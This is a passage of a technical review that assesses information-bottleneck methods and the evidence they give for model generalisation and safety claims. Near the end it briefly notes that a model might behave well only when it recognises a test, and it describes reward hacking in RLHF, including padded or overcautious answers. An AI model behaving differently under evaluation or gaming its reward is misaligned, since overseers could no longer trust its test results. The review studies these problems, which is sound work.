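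*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) extends these tests to ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. It reports substantial gains over networks without a bottleneck on images with common corruptions and on unaltered photographs that are unusually hard to classify. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images also rose, so some of the gain may come from a better classifier overall.

Other tests measure whether a model can recognise unfamiliar data, not whether it classifies shifted data correctly. Fischer set a threshold at which networks trained on Fashion-MNIST accepted 95% of familiar images. At that threshold, an ordinary network accepted 59% of handwritten digits as familiar, and the CEB network accepted 0.1%. More compression did not always help. A weakly compressed VIB network accepted no images of random noise, but a strongly compressed one accepted 81% of them, compared with 36% for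 the ordinary network.

*Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2025) claims state-of-the-art "out-of-distribution robustness" for a new bottleneck training method. The evidence is a set of detection scores on MNIST, 99.9% for the new method and 93.7% for VIB. On the ordinary MNIST test set, the new method's accuracy was 98.8% and VIB's was 97.6%. Alemi and colleagues reported about 98.9% for VIB in 2016, so the comparison may exaggerate the improvement in accuracy.

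Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, use "information bottleneck" to mean a narrow layer rather than a training objective. They trained recurrent networks to predict the next step of a time series. Each series came from a three-variable system that they randomly rotated into ten dimensions. They trained on three systems, including the chaotic Lorenz system, and tested on new rotations of these and on three systems that were not in the training data.

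The networks with the narrow layer predicted both kinds of new data, while those without it fitted the training data but failed on both. However, error fell as the layer widened to ten, the dimension of the input, and rose slightly beyond that, so tightening the bottleneck below ten made predictions worse.

Rajpal and Goodman measured an information bottleneck loss during training but did not train the networks to reduce it. Because the layer is noise-free, the compression term in that loss is infinite unless someone adds noise or a numerical correction. Removing the layer also removed the only part of the network that they trained by gradient descent. Since layers wider than the input did almost as well as the best one, having a trained layer may have mattered more than making it narrow.

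## Checking the claim when future tasks or rare cases matter

When only the data distribution changes, the representation may still contain what the model needs. But a new task can require information that the encoder has discarded, which neither a better decoder nor more labelled data can recover. Information about rare cases can similarly be lost when the weights, rather than the representation, are compressed.

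### When the new task needs a discarded bit

In the three-bit example, the first-bit code contains no information about the second bit, so any decoder that predicts that bit from it is right half the time, and retraining can't improve on that. With the colour code in the previous section, a developer with new labels could have retrained the decoder after the link between colour and label reversed, and got back to 90% accuracy.

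The first-bit code also loses accuracy on most other tasks. There are 256 yes-or-no tasks on three bits, and the code solves four of them perfectly: the first bit, its opposite and the two constant answers. Averaged over all 256, the best decoder for this code is right on 69% of inputs. A decoder that receives no code and always gives the more common answer is right on 64%. A decoder with the full copy is right on 100%.

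If the label Y is a function of the input, an exactly minimal sufficient code contains the label and nothing else about the input. Its information about a future target Y′ is I(Y;Y′), which is zero if the two tasks are unrelated.

Real networks seldom compress all the way to the minimal code. The last layer of a classifier may still be useful for a new task, but only because the compression is incomplete, and a stronger bottleneck penalty would make it less useful.

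### Domain feature collapse

Almost all deployed classifiers also need to detect inputs of a kind they were never meant to classify. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that compression destroys this ability when all the training data come from one domain, such as chest X-rays. They divide the input into class features, which determine the label, and domain features, which show what kind of image it is. Knowing that an image is an X-ray helps a classifier reject a photograph of a cat, but not tell one disease from another.

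Their theorem assumes that the domain features are independent of the class features, that the class features determine the label, and that the encoder adds no noise. Under these assumptions, every sufficient code that minimises the bottleneck objective has

I(domain features; Z) = 0

The proof compares sufficient codes. They all have the same I(Z;Y), and without noise I(X;Z) equals H(Z), so the best one has the lowest entropy. A code that depends only on domain features has no information about the label, so it isn't sufficient. A code that depends on both kinds of feature needs H(Y) bits for the label and more bits for the domain features. The sufficient code with the lowest entropy therefore uses only class features.

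Independence is a strong assumption. If one hospital's scanner produced most of the images of sick patients, that scanner's marks would carry information about the label, and the minimal code would retain that information. In a varied dataset such as ImageNet, the classes span many domains, so features that identify the domain also help to identify the class. Yang and colleagues say this is why standard benchmarks had not exposed the problem.

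The theorem doesn't show that detection must fail, although the paper calls the collapse inevitable. Suppose the second of the three bits marks the domain, and is always 0 in training and 1 for foreign inputs. One encoder outputs the first bit. Another does the same when the second bit is 0, but outputs a special symbol when it is 1. Their codes are identical on all training data, so the objective has the same value for both, yet the second encoder flags every foreign input. A feature that never varies in training has zero mutual information with any code, even a full copy of the input. (The proof excludes variables with zero entropy, but the domain label has zero entropy in this setting.) The objective therefore neither rewards nor penalises detecting foreign inputs.

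For partial compression, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess a variable from a little information about it. With equal numbers of familiar and foreign inputs, a detector's error rate e must satisfy

h(e) ≥ 1 − I(domain; Z)

where h(e) is again the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If the code holds 0.1 bits about the domain, any detector that uses it is wrong at least 32% of the time. Accurate detection therefore proves that the information is there. Poor detection doesn't prove that it is missing, because the detector may be using it badly. The paper acknowledges this, and that its experiments don't measure the information directly.

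The experiments cover 11 datasets, each from a single domain, including satellite images, butterflies, playing cards and slides of colon tissue. For each dataset, the team held out a third of the classes, trained on the rest, and tested whether detectors could flag images as unfamiliar if they came from the held-out classes or from eight other datasets, such as handwritten digits and house numbers. The table gives the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly rejects when it is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The figures are averages for a fine-tuned ResNet50 over ten of the datasets. The team excluded the other, a set of rock photographs, as an outlier.

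| Detector | Held-out classes, same domain | Images from other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Distance from the training classes (Mahalanobis) | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, trained network | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, pretrained network | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Pretrained filter, then nearest neighbours in trained network | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The pretrained network is DINOv2, which learned from a wide variety of images without labels. The filter rejects an image if it is further from its neighbours in the training set than 99% of training images are from theirs. A detector based on the trained network then checks the images that pass. This nearly solves the problem of foreign images, with almost no loss of performance on held-out classes. The filter worked badly on the rock photographs, with a false-alarm rate of 52.5%, because a few odd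 training images, including what looks like a marble countertop, had raised its threshold.

The results support the filter more than the theorem. The first three detectors all use the same trained network, but their false-alarm rates on foreign images range from 16.2% to 38.9%. For kidney tissue, the rate is 76.6% with the classifier's confidence and 3.8% with the Mahalanobis distance. The network must therefore have kept a good deal of information about the domain, and much of the failure lies in how the weaker detectors use it. (The paper's abstract gives a rate of 53% for detecting handwritten digits with a colon-tissue model. That is the average over all eight outside datasets, and the figure for digits is 38.2%.)

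None of these networks was trained with a bottleneck penalty. Fischer trained a Fashion-MNIST network with one, and the compressed network was far better than an ordinary one at rejecting handwritten digits. Whether compression harms detection in practice therefore depends on the method and the data. A developer is safer keeping a second, broader representation for detecting foreign inputs if the application requires it.

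### Rare cases and the cost of not memorising

A model can also fail on rare examples of the task it was trained for. Here the problem is a limit on the information in the weights, because the model has to remember individual training examples to handle others like them.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Images of birds, for instance, include many species, angles and surroundings. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a training set usually contains many singletons, each the only example from its subpopulation. Some singletons come from subpopulations so rare that the model will probably never encounter another member. Others come from subpopulations that make up about one example in n, where n is the size of the training set, and remembering their labels improves accuracy on new data. The learner can't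 distinguish the two kinds from one example each, so it has to remember all the singletons to get that improvement.

In the basic model, where labels are correct, the cost of not doing so is

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that the training set contains exactly one example from it. Feldman calculates it for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations, n = 50,000 examples and ten classes, τ₁ is about 0.47/n and 17% of the examples are singletons. The best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

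This case shows that the generalisation gap can be misleading. The best learner makes no training errors and gets 15% of new examples wrong, so its gap is 15 points. Suppose another learner fits everything except the singletons, for which it guesses one of the ten classes. It gets about 15% of the training examples and 22% of new examples wrong. Restricting memorisation therefore roughly halves the gap, to 7 points, but increases the error on new examples.

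Feldman defines the memorisation of a label as the probability that the model gets the example right after training on it, minus the same probability when that example is left out. The average of this difference over the training set equals the generalisation gap in expectation. A method that keeps memorisation low therefore also keeps the gap low, but raises the error if the data have a long tail.

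Memorisation also weakens the guarantees based on information in the weights. If the 8,500 singleton labels in the Zipf example can't be predicted from the other data, storing them takes about 19,600 nats. The true error rate is 15%, but even with no training errors, McAllester's bound then can't guarantee a rate below 78%, and the tighter PAC-Bayes bound described earlier can't guarantee one below 32%.

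The argument depends on three conditions. Subpopulations with frequencies around 1/n must make up a substantial part of the distribution, because otherwise τ₁ is negligible. The learner must be unable to infer a singleton's label from the rest of the data. Fitting one member of a subpopulation must also make the model more likely to be right about the others. Feldman shows that this last condition holds for some linear classifiers and argues that it is likely to hold for deep networks.

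Some experimental evidence comes from differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can influence the model. Papernot and colleagues, whose results Feldman cites, reached 98% accuracy on MNIST with such training and 99.2% without it. On SVHN, whose images of house numbers are more varied, they reached 82.7% with it and 92.8% without it. The larger loss on SVHN fits the theory, although private training also adds noise, which can lower accuracy for other reasons.

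Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that this theory doesn't distinguish valid rare cases from mislabelled or corrupted ones. The distinction matters because a method that suppresses noise may also discard the unusual cases that make a model fair to small groups. However, the data alone may not be enough to tell the two apart. If a label is the only evidence about its subpopulation, a developer needs another source, such as a second annotator, to find out whether the label is wrong.

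### When a model must retain whole examples

Feldman's result concerns labels, which take only a few bits each. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks for which a nearly optimal model must contain most of the content of its singletons, including details irrelevant to the task.

In the next-symbol task, each subpopulation has its own reference string of d random bits. A training example consists of the subpopulation's name, the start of its string up to a random point, and the next bit as the label. Random noise flips some of the bits. At test time, the model receives another noisy beginning and must predict the next bit. For a subpopulation with one training example, its best prediction is the bit at that position in the example. Since the test could ask for any position, the model needs the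 whole example, including the flipped bits, which it can't tell apart from the rest.

Brown and colleagues measure what the model reveals about its training set S to someone who already knows the true distribution, reference strings included. This isolates the accidents of the sample. With f for the flip rate, they prove that

I(S; model | distribution) ≥ s × (d+1)/2 × [h(f) − h(2ε / (p(1−2f)²))] − n log₂ N

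where s is the expected number of singletons, p is the probability that a new example belongs to a subpopulation seen exactly once, N is the number of subpopulations, and ε is how far the model's error exceeds that of the best learner.

With 50,000 equally common subpopulations, 50,000 examples, strings of 1,000 bits and a flip rate of 10%, about 18,400 of the examples (37%) are singletons. A model as accurate as the best learner must contain at least 3.5 million bits of information specific to its sample. If its error is 0.1 percentage points above the minimum, this lower bound falls to 2.9 million bits. At 1 percentage point above, the bound is negative, so the theorem constrains only learners that are very close to optimal. As the strings get longer and the error approaches the minimum, the model has to retain nearly all the information in its singletons, but the theorem doesn't show this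 for the other 63% of examples.

In a second task, each subpopulation fixes a few of the d bits and leaves the rest random, and the model must identify the subpopulation. Someone who knew which bits were fixed could write a very short model, but one example per subpopulation isn't enough to identify those bits, so the learner must store a number of bits proportional to n × d, most of them irrelevant. Brown and colleagues trained logistic regression and neural networks on synthetic data of this kind and, using only the models' outputs, recovered on average more than 97% of the singletons' bits.

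Both results depend on the data distribution. A constant fraction of the training set must consist of singletons, and relevant and irrelevant details must be indistinguishable in a single example. The proofs also assume the subpopulations are independent, which greatly simplifies real text and images, though according to the paper, weaker versions should hold without this. The learner must not know the distribution in advance, since otherwise it could output the best model without using the sample. More data also removes the effect, because once n is well above N log N, there are probably no singletons left and a much smaller model may be enough.

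These results rule out a small I(S;W), the information the weights contain about the training set, but they still allow a small representation. A network can store millions of bits in its weights and still give each input a short code, as the memorising encoder did. In the example with 2.9 million bits, Xu and Raginsky's limit on the average gap is about 4.5, which is too large to be useful because the loss never exceeds 1. On such data, a developer can't have both nearly optimal accuracy and a useful bound of this type.

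### Keeping everything for tasks with a checker

Achille and Soatto, who had argued for penalising the information in the weights, recommended the opposite in 2025 for a different kind of problem. They consider a solver that faces unforeseen tasks, such as writing code that must pass given tests or proving a theorem with a proof checker. Each task has a checker that tests whether a proposed answer is correct. The solver can always succeed eventually by trying every possible answer, so the important measure is how long it takes.

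If the solver gives a successful line of reasoning the probability p, and that line has T steps, the search time is T/p. Each halving of p doubles the time. Training on a dataset D can raise p, and the effect is

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D)

where h is the successful line of reasoning. I(h : D) is algorithmic mutual information, the number of bits by which D shortens the description of h. A solution of 100 steps with a probability of 2^−20 takes about 100 million steps to find. If the training data share 10 bits with it, the time falls to about 100,000 steps.

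Nobody knows in advance which facts a later task will require. A fact that doesn't help with the training task may shorten a later search, so Achille and Soatto conclude that the model should share as much information as possible with its training data. They support this with a model of text in which the world contains endless fixed facts, a few mentioned often and most rarely, so a longer text always contains more facts worth remembering. When memory is limited, the solver has to choose which facts to keep, and it uses some of its memory for facts that haven't yet proved useful.

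The speed-up formula follows almost directly from the definition of search time, so the argument depends mainly on whether that definition fits the problem. It fits only when a program can check candidate answers. Someone reading a medical scan can't try diagnoses until a program accepts one, and a wrong diagnosis is an error rather than a delay. Achille and Soatto call their setting narrow and note that most real problems also involve learning from data what counts as a good answer. Even when answers can be checked, the benefit depends on the future resembling the past. If the solution shares no information with the training data, the speed-up is 1, which means no gain. If past and future solutions are independent draws from one process, the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed the length of the shortest program that describes the process.

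### Deciding in advance what future tasks may ignore

Without a checker, a developer can still compress safely by restricting which tasks may come up. In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021), Dubois, Bloem-Reddy and colleagues consider all tasks whose answers stay the same under chosen transformations of the input, such as small rotations or changes in brightness, so nobody has to list the tasks.

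The method groups inputs that the transformations turn into one another. Let M(X) be the name of the group that X belongs to. Every allowed task treats the members of a group alike, so M(X) contains all the information that any of these tasks could need. Predicting M(X) is itself an allowed task, and it is the hardest one. If a code Z lets a decoder predict M(X) with an average log loss of δ bits, then on every allowed task the best decoder for Z loses at most δ bits compared with the best decoder for X. The smallest number of bits that achieves this is

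H(M(X)) − δ

for δ up to H(M(X)).

In the three-bit example, suppose that no future task depends on the third bit. M(X) is then the first two bits, and a 2-bit code is enough for every allowed task. The first-bit code saves one more bit but allows a loss of δ = 1, which occurs if the next task is the second bit. The savings can be much larger. For 100 coin flips whose order never matters, the number of heads is enough, and its entropy is about 4.4 bits, compared with 100 for the full sequence. The ordinary bottleneck for a fixed label is the special case in which inputs with the same label form a group.

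Dubois and colleagues trained compressors to recognise altered versions of the same image. On STL10, a set of small photographs, one of these compressors used 121 times fewer bits than the lossless PNG format with no loss of classification accuracy. JPEG used 3 times fewer bits than PNG and lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. On MNIST, another of their compressors needed 185, 79 or 6 bits per digit, depending on which of three sets of transformations was used. All three sets left the digit's identity unchanged, but with the last set the compressor discarded almost everything else.

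Their largest experiment used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. Here the "transformation" replaces an image with its caption, so the allowed tasks are those that a detailed caption could answer. The team left CLIP unchanged and trained an extra stage to shorten its codes. They then tested the result on eight datasets that this stage had never seen, training a small classifier on each. Five of them were:

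| Dataset | JPEG, bits per image | Shortened CLIP, bits per image | Accuracy, original CLIP code | Accuracy, shortened code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,490,000 | 1,350 | 76.5% | 76.3% |
| Food | 154,000 | 1,270 | 88.5% | 88.3% |
| Car models | 192,000 | 1,470 | 80.8% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,500 | 1,410 | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Tissue slides | 96,000 | 1,490 | 84.5% | 80.9% |

Performance fell little or not at all on four of the five datasets. It fell 3.6 points on tissue slides, perhaps because ordinary captions rarely describe what a pathologist looks for.

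The theorem concerns the best possible decoder, whereas these accuracies come from decoders trained on limited data. To check that the codes had kept all the necessary information, Dubois and colleagues looked for images with identical codes but different labels and found none. This is weak evidence, because codes of more than 1,000 bits would almost never match by chance, even if they contained nothing useful about the label.

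The guarantee requires every future task to be invariant to the chosen transformations, and new inputs to follow the distribution for which the loss was calculated. If both conditions hold, it covers the worst task as well as the average one. Otherwise it doesn't apply, and information the encoder discarded can't be recovered from the code. For example, a code built around captions may make it impossible to outline an object in the image. Dubois and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a copy of the original data. This is sound advice for stored images, but it doesn't help a deployed model whose encoder has already discarded information it needs.

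### Learning from a sample of tasks

Another option is to assume that future tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Tasks then take the place of single examples in an ordinary generalisation bound. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) applies this to behavioural cloning, which trains a model to imitate recorded actions. The bottleneck is a "blindfold" that hides part of the task from the human demonstrator, who has to explore to solve it. The recordings used for training still contain the full view. The idea is that a habit of exploring carries over to new tasks better than a direct route to one goal.

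For m tasks drawn at random and n demonstrations of each, they prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ the average shortfall in reward on new tasks is at most about

RH × [e₁ + e₂ + √(I(T;Z) |A| ln(|A|/δ) / m) + ln(|Π|m/δ) / n]

R is the highest total reward and H is the number of steps in an attempt. The expert departs from optimal actions at a rate e₁, and the clone departs from the expert at a rate e₂ on the recorded steps. |A| is the number of possible actions and |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers. I(T;Z), which the blindfold reduces, is the information about the task T in the expert's internal representation Z. The formula leaves out constants and smaller terms. It assumes that the expert acts deterministically and that the expert's policy is among those the learner considers.

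The theorem shows which way the gap should move, but its bound is vacuous in the experiments. One of the games is a maze with 4 actions, up to 500 steps and 200 training levels. If the expert has 1 nat of information about the level, R is 1 and δ is 0.05, the task term alone allows a shortfall of 148, when the largest possible shortfall is 1. That term falls below 1 only if the expert has no more than about 0.00005 nats.

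In the maze and a harder game with locks and keys, clones of ordinary and blindfolded players both came close to the maximum score on the training levels. On new levels, the blindfolded players' clone kept improving during training, while the ordinary players' clone got slightly worse. Blindfolded players took more steps per maze, 52 on average instead of 29, so their recordings contained more data. To test whether this explained the difference, Zisselman and colleagues gave the ordinary players' clone enough extra demonstrations to match the total number of steps, and it still did badly on new levels.

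They also trained a robot arm to insert pegs into holes of matching shape. With demonstrations for a square and a star only, the success rates were:

| Demonstrator's view | Square (trained) | Star (trained) | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise over the image | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Severe noise over the image | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
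| Shape of the hole hidden | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

The improvement on new shapes is very large. Success on the trained shapes also rose, so part of the benefit may come from learning to recover from small errors, which would help with any shape. Under severe noise, the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time, and the robot did worse on the trained shapes than with the full view. The theorem requires a finite number of actions, so it doesn't cover this experiment, in which the robot's movements are continuous.

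None of this supports compressing the trained model, which received the full images and had no bottleneck penalty. The guarantee is also weaker than the one for chosen transformations because it limits only the average shortfall over tasks. If one shape accounts for 2% of all pegs, a robot that always fails on it can still average 98% success.

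## Assessing a safety claim from start to finish

Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe to deploy because training with an information bottleneck makes it generalise to unseen data. The following questions show how much the argument can support.

1. Which unseen data does the claim cover? New examples from the training distribution, the same task under a changed distribution, and a new task each need different evidence.
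2. Which estimator produced the information values, and in which direction does it err? Some papers train with a bottleneck penalty and never measure I(X;Z) at all.
3. Did the encoder learn from the same sample? If it did, the bound needs an encoder-complexity term, as in the theorem of Kawaguchi and colleagues.
4. Is the bound below 1 once every constant is included? Lyu and colleagues call a standard bottleneck bound vacuous in practical scenarios. For a classifier, the bound should also be below the error rate of guessing.
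5. What does the claim assume about distribution shift and future tasks? A density-ratio bound, for example, needs a known limit on how much more common any input can become.
6. What would a failure cost? The answer determines how low a failure rate the evidence has to establish.

### Comparison with a held-out test

A developer can also set aside labelled examples, train without them, and count the finished model's mistakes on them. For n independent cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured error rate can be from the true one:

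P(|measured − true| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin t is about 0.014, as given earlier. If the model gets 3% of the test cases wrong, its true error rate is between about 1.6% and 4.4%.

A model that makes no mistakes on the test gets a tighter limit. If its true failure rate is p, it passes all n cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 cases, this drops below 5% once p exceeds 0.0003, so the test puts the failure rate at no more than about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence, and the rule of thumb for n cases is 3/n.

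The test doesn't require knowing the weights, the representation or the training method. The memorising encoder fails it because it gets half the cases wrong. The leading term of Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound would match the margin of 0.014 with 10,000 training examples only if the information total were below 2.7 bits, even ignoring the other factors. Their best estimate of that total for an image classifier was about 21,500.

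The main limitation of both a held-out test and a bottleneck bound is that they apply only to the distribution that supplied the examples. A test set from the training distribution would give the colour rule 90% accuracy, although its accuracy in deployment is 10%. A developer who can get labelled cases from deployment can run the test on those instead. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to deployment as it was when the cases were collected, whatever the training distribution was.

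Even realistic test cases may not be enough. Current AI models often identify their input as a likely test, so test and deployment may differ in a way the model can detect. A model that behaves well only when it identifies a likely test could pass all 10,000 cases.

The bottleneck can still help in two ways that a test can't. It can serve as a training objective, and developers can use it to compare models without using up test data. If a developer tests 100 finished models on the same 10,000 cases, the margin of error that holds for all of them at once is 2.0 percentage points, up from 1.4 for a single model. If the developer keeps adjusting the model in response to its test results, that margin no longer holds. A measure such as V-minimality can narrow down the candidates before testing, but it ranked two networks correctly only about 74% of the time, which is too unreliable for approving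 a model.

### Rare and costly failures

Suppose a model answers a million requests a day, and one request in 10,000 is of a kind that always makes it fail badly. Its average failure rate is 0.01%, or 100 bad failures a day. A test of 10,000 ordinary requests has a 37% chance of containing no request of this kind, in which case the model passes. A bottleneck bound of 0.05 would be remarkably good for a neural network, but it would allow 50,000 failures a day.

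The gap is larger for costs, because the theorems require a loss with a known maximum. A developer who wants to bound the average cost therefore has to scale the loss to the most expensive failure. If that failure costs $1 million, a bound of 0.05 limits the average cost to $50,000 per request. Passing 10,000 cases without a failure lowers that limit to $300, which is still far too high for most uses.

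To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million ordinary cases without a failure. Testing the dangerous kind of request directly takes far fewer cases. If the model handles 300 of those requests without a failure, its failure rate on them is at most about 1%. If they make up no more than one request in 10,000, they cause at most about one failure per million requests. This only works for dangers that someone has thought of and can sample.

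Mutual information is also an average over inputs, so rare cases hardly affect it. A code that marks whether a request is of the dangerous kind contains only 0.0015 bits more than one that doesn't. The bottleneck objective therefore has almost the same value whether the encoder keeps or discards the mark.

### A bottleneck on chains of reasoning

*Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* applies the objective to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. With q for the question, r for the reasoning and a for the correct answer, the aim is

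min I(q;r) − β I(r;a)

Good reasoning, on this view, leads to the answer and depends little on the details of the particular question. Neither term is computable, so the paper replaces them in stages. It first assumes that the overall distribution of reasoning texts stays fixed during training. The objective then becomes a difference of two entropies for each token (a word or part of a word):

β H(token | earlier tokens, q, a) − H(token | earlier tokens, q)

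Estimating the first entropy would be slow because it requires generating extra reasoning with the answer supplied. The paper therefore replaces the whole expression with −A × H, which takes one line of code. H is the ordinary entropy of the token, and A is its advantage, a standard estimate in reinforcement learning of how much better that token was than the alternatives. Training then rewards uncertainty at tokens with a positive advantage and penalises it at tokens with a negative one.

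The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, and 17,000 mathematics questions with integer answers. They compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and DAPO, on three sets of competition problems. The scores are the percentage of correct answers over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Training | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.8 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 31.5 |
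| PPO with bottleneck term | 67.3 | 20.3 | 13.6 | 33.7 |
| DAPO | 86.3 | 18.6 | 17.0 | 40.6 |
| DAPO with bottleneck term | 85.1 | 25.4 | 17.7 | 42.7 |

The average gain is about 2 points in both cases. The three sets contain only 40, 30 and 30 problems, so solving two more AIME problems on every attempt would produce the same gain. The table shows the checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) that scored best on these same problems, and it gives no spread over repeated runs. Averaging the ten best checkpoints gives similar gains, of 2.7 and 1.6 points. An ordinary entropy bonus lowered the scores, which suggests that the weighting by advantage matters, although the paper gave the bottleneck term a coefficient five times as large. These results are weak evidence for a small improvement.

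The paper also offers a generalisation bound, based on the theorem for learned encoders. To limit the information between the weights and the training set S, it treats the trained weights as a point mass, a distribution with all its probability on one exact value. It compares this with a Gaussian of standard deviation σ around the starting weights, and its lemma states that

I(weights; S) ≤ ‖Δθ‖² / (2σ²) + (d/2) ln(2πσ²)

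where Δθ is the change in the weights and d is their number.

The lemma is wrong, because the KL divergence of a point mass from a Gaussian is infinite. In the earlier single-weight example, each extra decimal digit of precision added about 2.3 nats, and a point mass fixes the weight to infinitely many digits. The lemma's formula omits this infinite part, so it can be negative, which no upper bound on mutual information can be. If a million weights each move by 0.01 and σ is 0.01, the formula gives about −3.2 million nats.

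The usual repair is to add Gaussian noise to the trained weights, which leaves only the first term but increases H(encoder|S). The reasoning paper's version of the theorem omits H(encoder|S). Sefidgaran and colleagues had already objected that, because of such terms, the original theorem depends on entropies rather than on mutual information. They also could not derive the theorem's reported rate.

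Even without H(encoder|S), the repaired bound would probably be vacuous. If a billion of the weights each move by 0.0001 and the noise has the same size, the first term is 500 million nats, and with 17,000 questions the bound is about 170. Bringing it down to 1 would take noise about 170 times as large as the change in each weight, which would probably wipe out what the model had learned. The paper gives no value for its bound, and nobody can calculate one from the final formula, which omits σ.

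The theorem also doesn't match the training method. Its proof relies on the model seeing only the question, which means its reasoning has the same distribution whether or not the answer is also known. The two entropies in the objective are then equal, and the loss reduces to (β − 1) H(r|q). The theorem requires β to be at least 2, so a smaller loss means less random reasoning everywhere. But under DAPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage, the training rule encourages more randomness in correct responses. A valid bound of this form would therefore not justify the rule.

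The bound would in any case apply to new questions from the training collection, whereas the experiments use competition problems. The paper also notes that overfitting is rarely a concern in this kind of training, so the gap that the theorem addresses may not be the main problem. None of this matters much when a wrong answer does little harm and is easy to check, but the paper would be poor support for a safety claim.

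### A bottleneck on human-readable concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. A person can inspect the concepts and correct mistakes. A common problem is leakage, where the numbers that represent the concepts also carry other information about the image. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* adds a penalty on I(X;C), the information between the image X and the concepts C, to reduce leakage. The penalty has two versions, one based on a bound on I(X;C) and the other on an estimate of it.

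The paper tests both on photographs of 200 bird species (CUB), 50 animal species (AwA2) and 32 kinds of object (aPY). The table shows class accuracy for four kinds of concept model.

| Model and dataset | No penalty | Bound version | Estimator version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft joint model, CUB | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% |
| ProbCBM, CUB | 71.8% | 74.1% | 73.4% |
| IntCEM, CUB | 75.9% | 77.8% | 77.3% |
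| Soft joint model, AwA2 | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| AR-CBM, AwA2 | 88.4% | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| Soft joint model, aPY | 79.7% | 85.0% | 86.0% |

On CUB, every penalised model in the main results was more accurate than the same model without the penalty, but on AwA2, 7 of the 14 penalised models were less accurate. The large gain on aPY was for one of the simpler models, and the more recent ones gained about a point at most. Training time can matter more than the penalty. Ten times as many passes through the data raised the plain soft joint model's accuracy on CUB from 70.8% to 79.5%, and the penalty then added 1.1 to 1.5 points.

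The results on leakage are more consistent. One score measures how much more each predicted concept reveals about other concepts than the true concept would. On CUB, this score fell with the penalty from 4.7 to 2.0 for the soft joint model and from 8.7 to about 6.1 for IntCEM. The penalised models also generally gained more from human corrections, although the soft joint model lost this advantage when 64 of the 112 bird concepts were replaced with random ones. A developer who wants people to supervise a model through its concepts has a good reason to try the penalty.

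However, compression may not be the cause. In the soft joint model, penalising I(X;C) increased its estimated value. The paper's explanation is that the plain model "over-compresses" and loses useful features, while the penalised model keeps more of what the task needs. That may be true, but then accuracy rose and leakage fell in a model that compressed less. The estimates also rely on small random samples and the assumption that concept scores are Gaussian.

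The paper claims a theoretical advantage as well. It states that the true risk of the penalised model satisfies

risk ≤ B − D × [1 / (2√(2N(K + k))) − β]

where B is the PAC-Bayes bound for the plain model, K is that model's KL divergence and D is the reduction in KL that the penalty is supposed to cause. N is the number of training examples, and k is a small term for the confidence level. The new limit is lower than B only if β is smaller than the fraction in brackets. With the 4,796 training images of CUB and 95% confidence, the fraction is at most about 0.002, even if K is zero. The experiments used β = 0.5, and the smallest value in the paper's comparison of settings was 0.1. At 0.5, the formula gives a worse limit than B, by about half a unit for every nat of D.

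The proof also errs by applying the PAC-Bayes theorem to cross-entropy without capping the loss, and by using Achille and Soatto's one-way link from weights to activations in the wrong direction.

Even if the upper limit on error were smaller, this would not show that the error itself was smaller. Suppose one model has an error of 10% and a proven upper limit of 60%, and another has an error of 20% and a proven upper limit of 40%. Both limits are correct, but the model with the smaller upper limit makes twice as many mistakes. We can prove that one model is better only if its upper limit is below a lower limit for the other.

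A held-out test gives both a lower and an upper limit on accuracy. The aPY test set has 4,909 images, which gives a margin of 1.9 percentage points. A model with a measured accuracy of 86.0% is therefore at least 84.1% accurate, and one with 79.7% is at most 81.6% accurate. If nobody used the test images to choose between models, this shows a real improvement on that distribution without the theorem. On CUB, the margin is 1.8 points, so the ranges for 70.8% and 72.7% overlap. Comparing the two models image by image might still show which is more accurate.

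### Bottlenecks in reward models

The most direct safety use of the bottleneck is in reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. A language model is then trained to produce answers with high scores. Reward hacking happens when the language model produces bad answers that score well, for example answers that are padded, repetitive or overcautious.

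*InfoRM* (2024) introduced a reward model with a variational bottleneck, which Miao, Ding and colleagues extended in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). The encoder is a language model that outputs a mean and a variance, as in VIB, and a small decoder turns the resulting code into a score. The code is meant to keep what people care about and drop features such as length.

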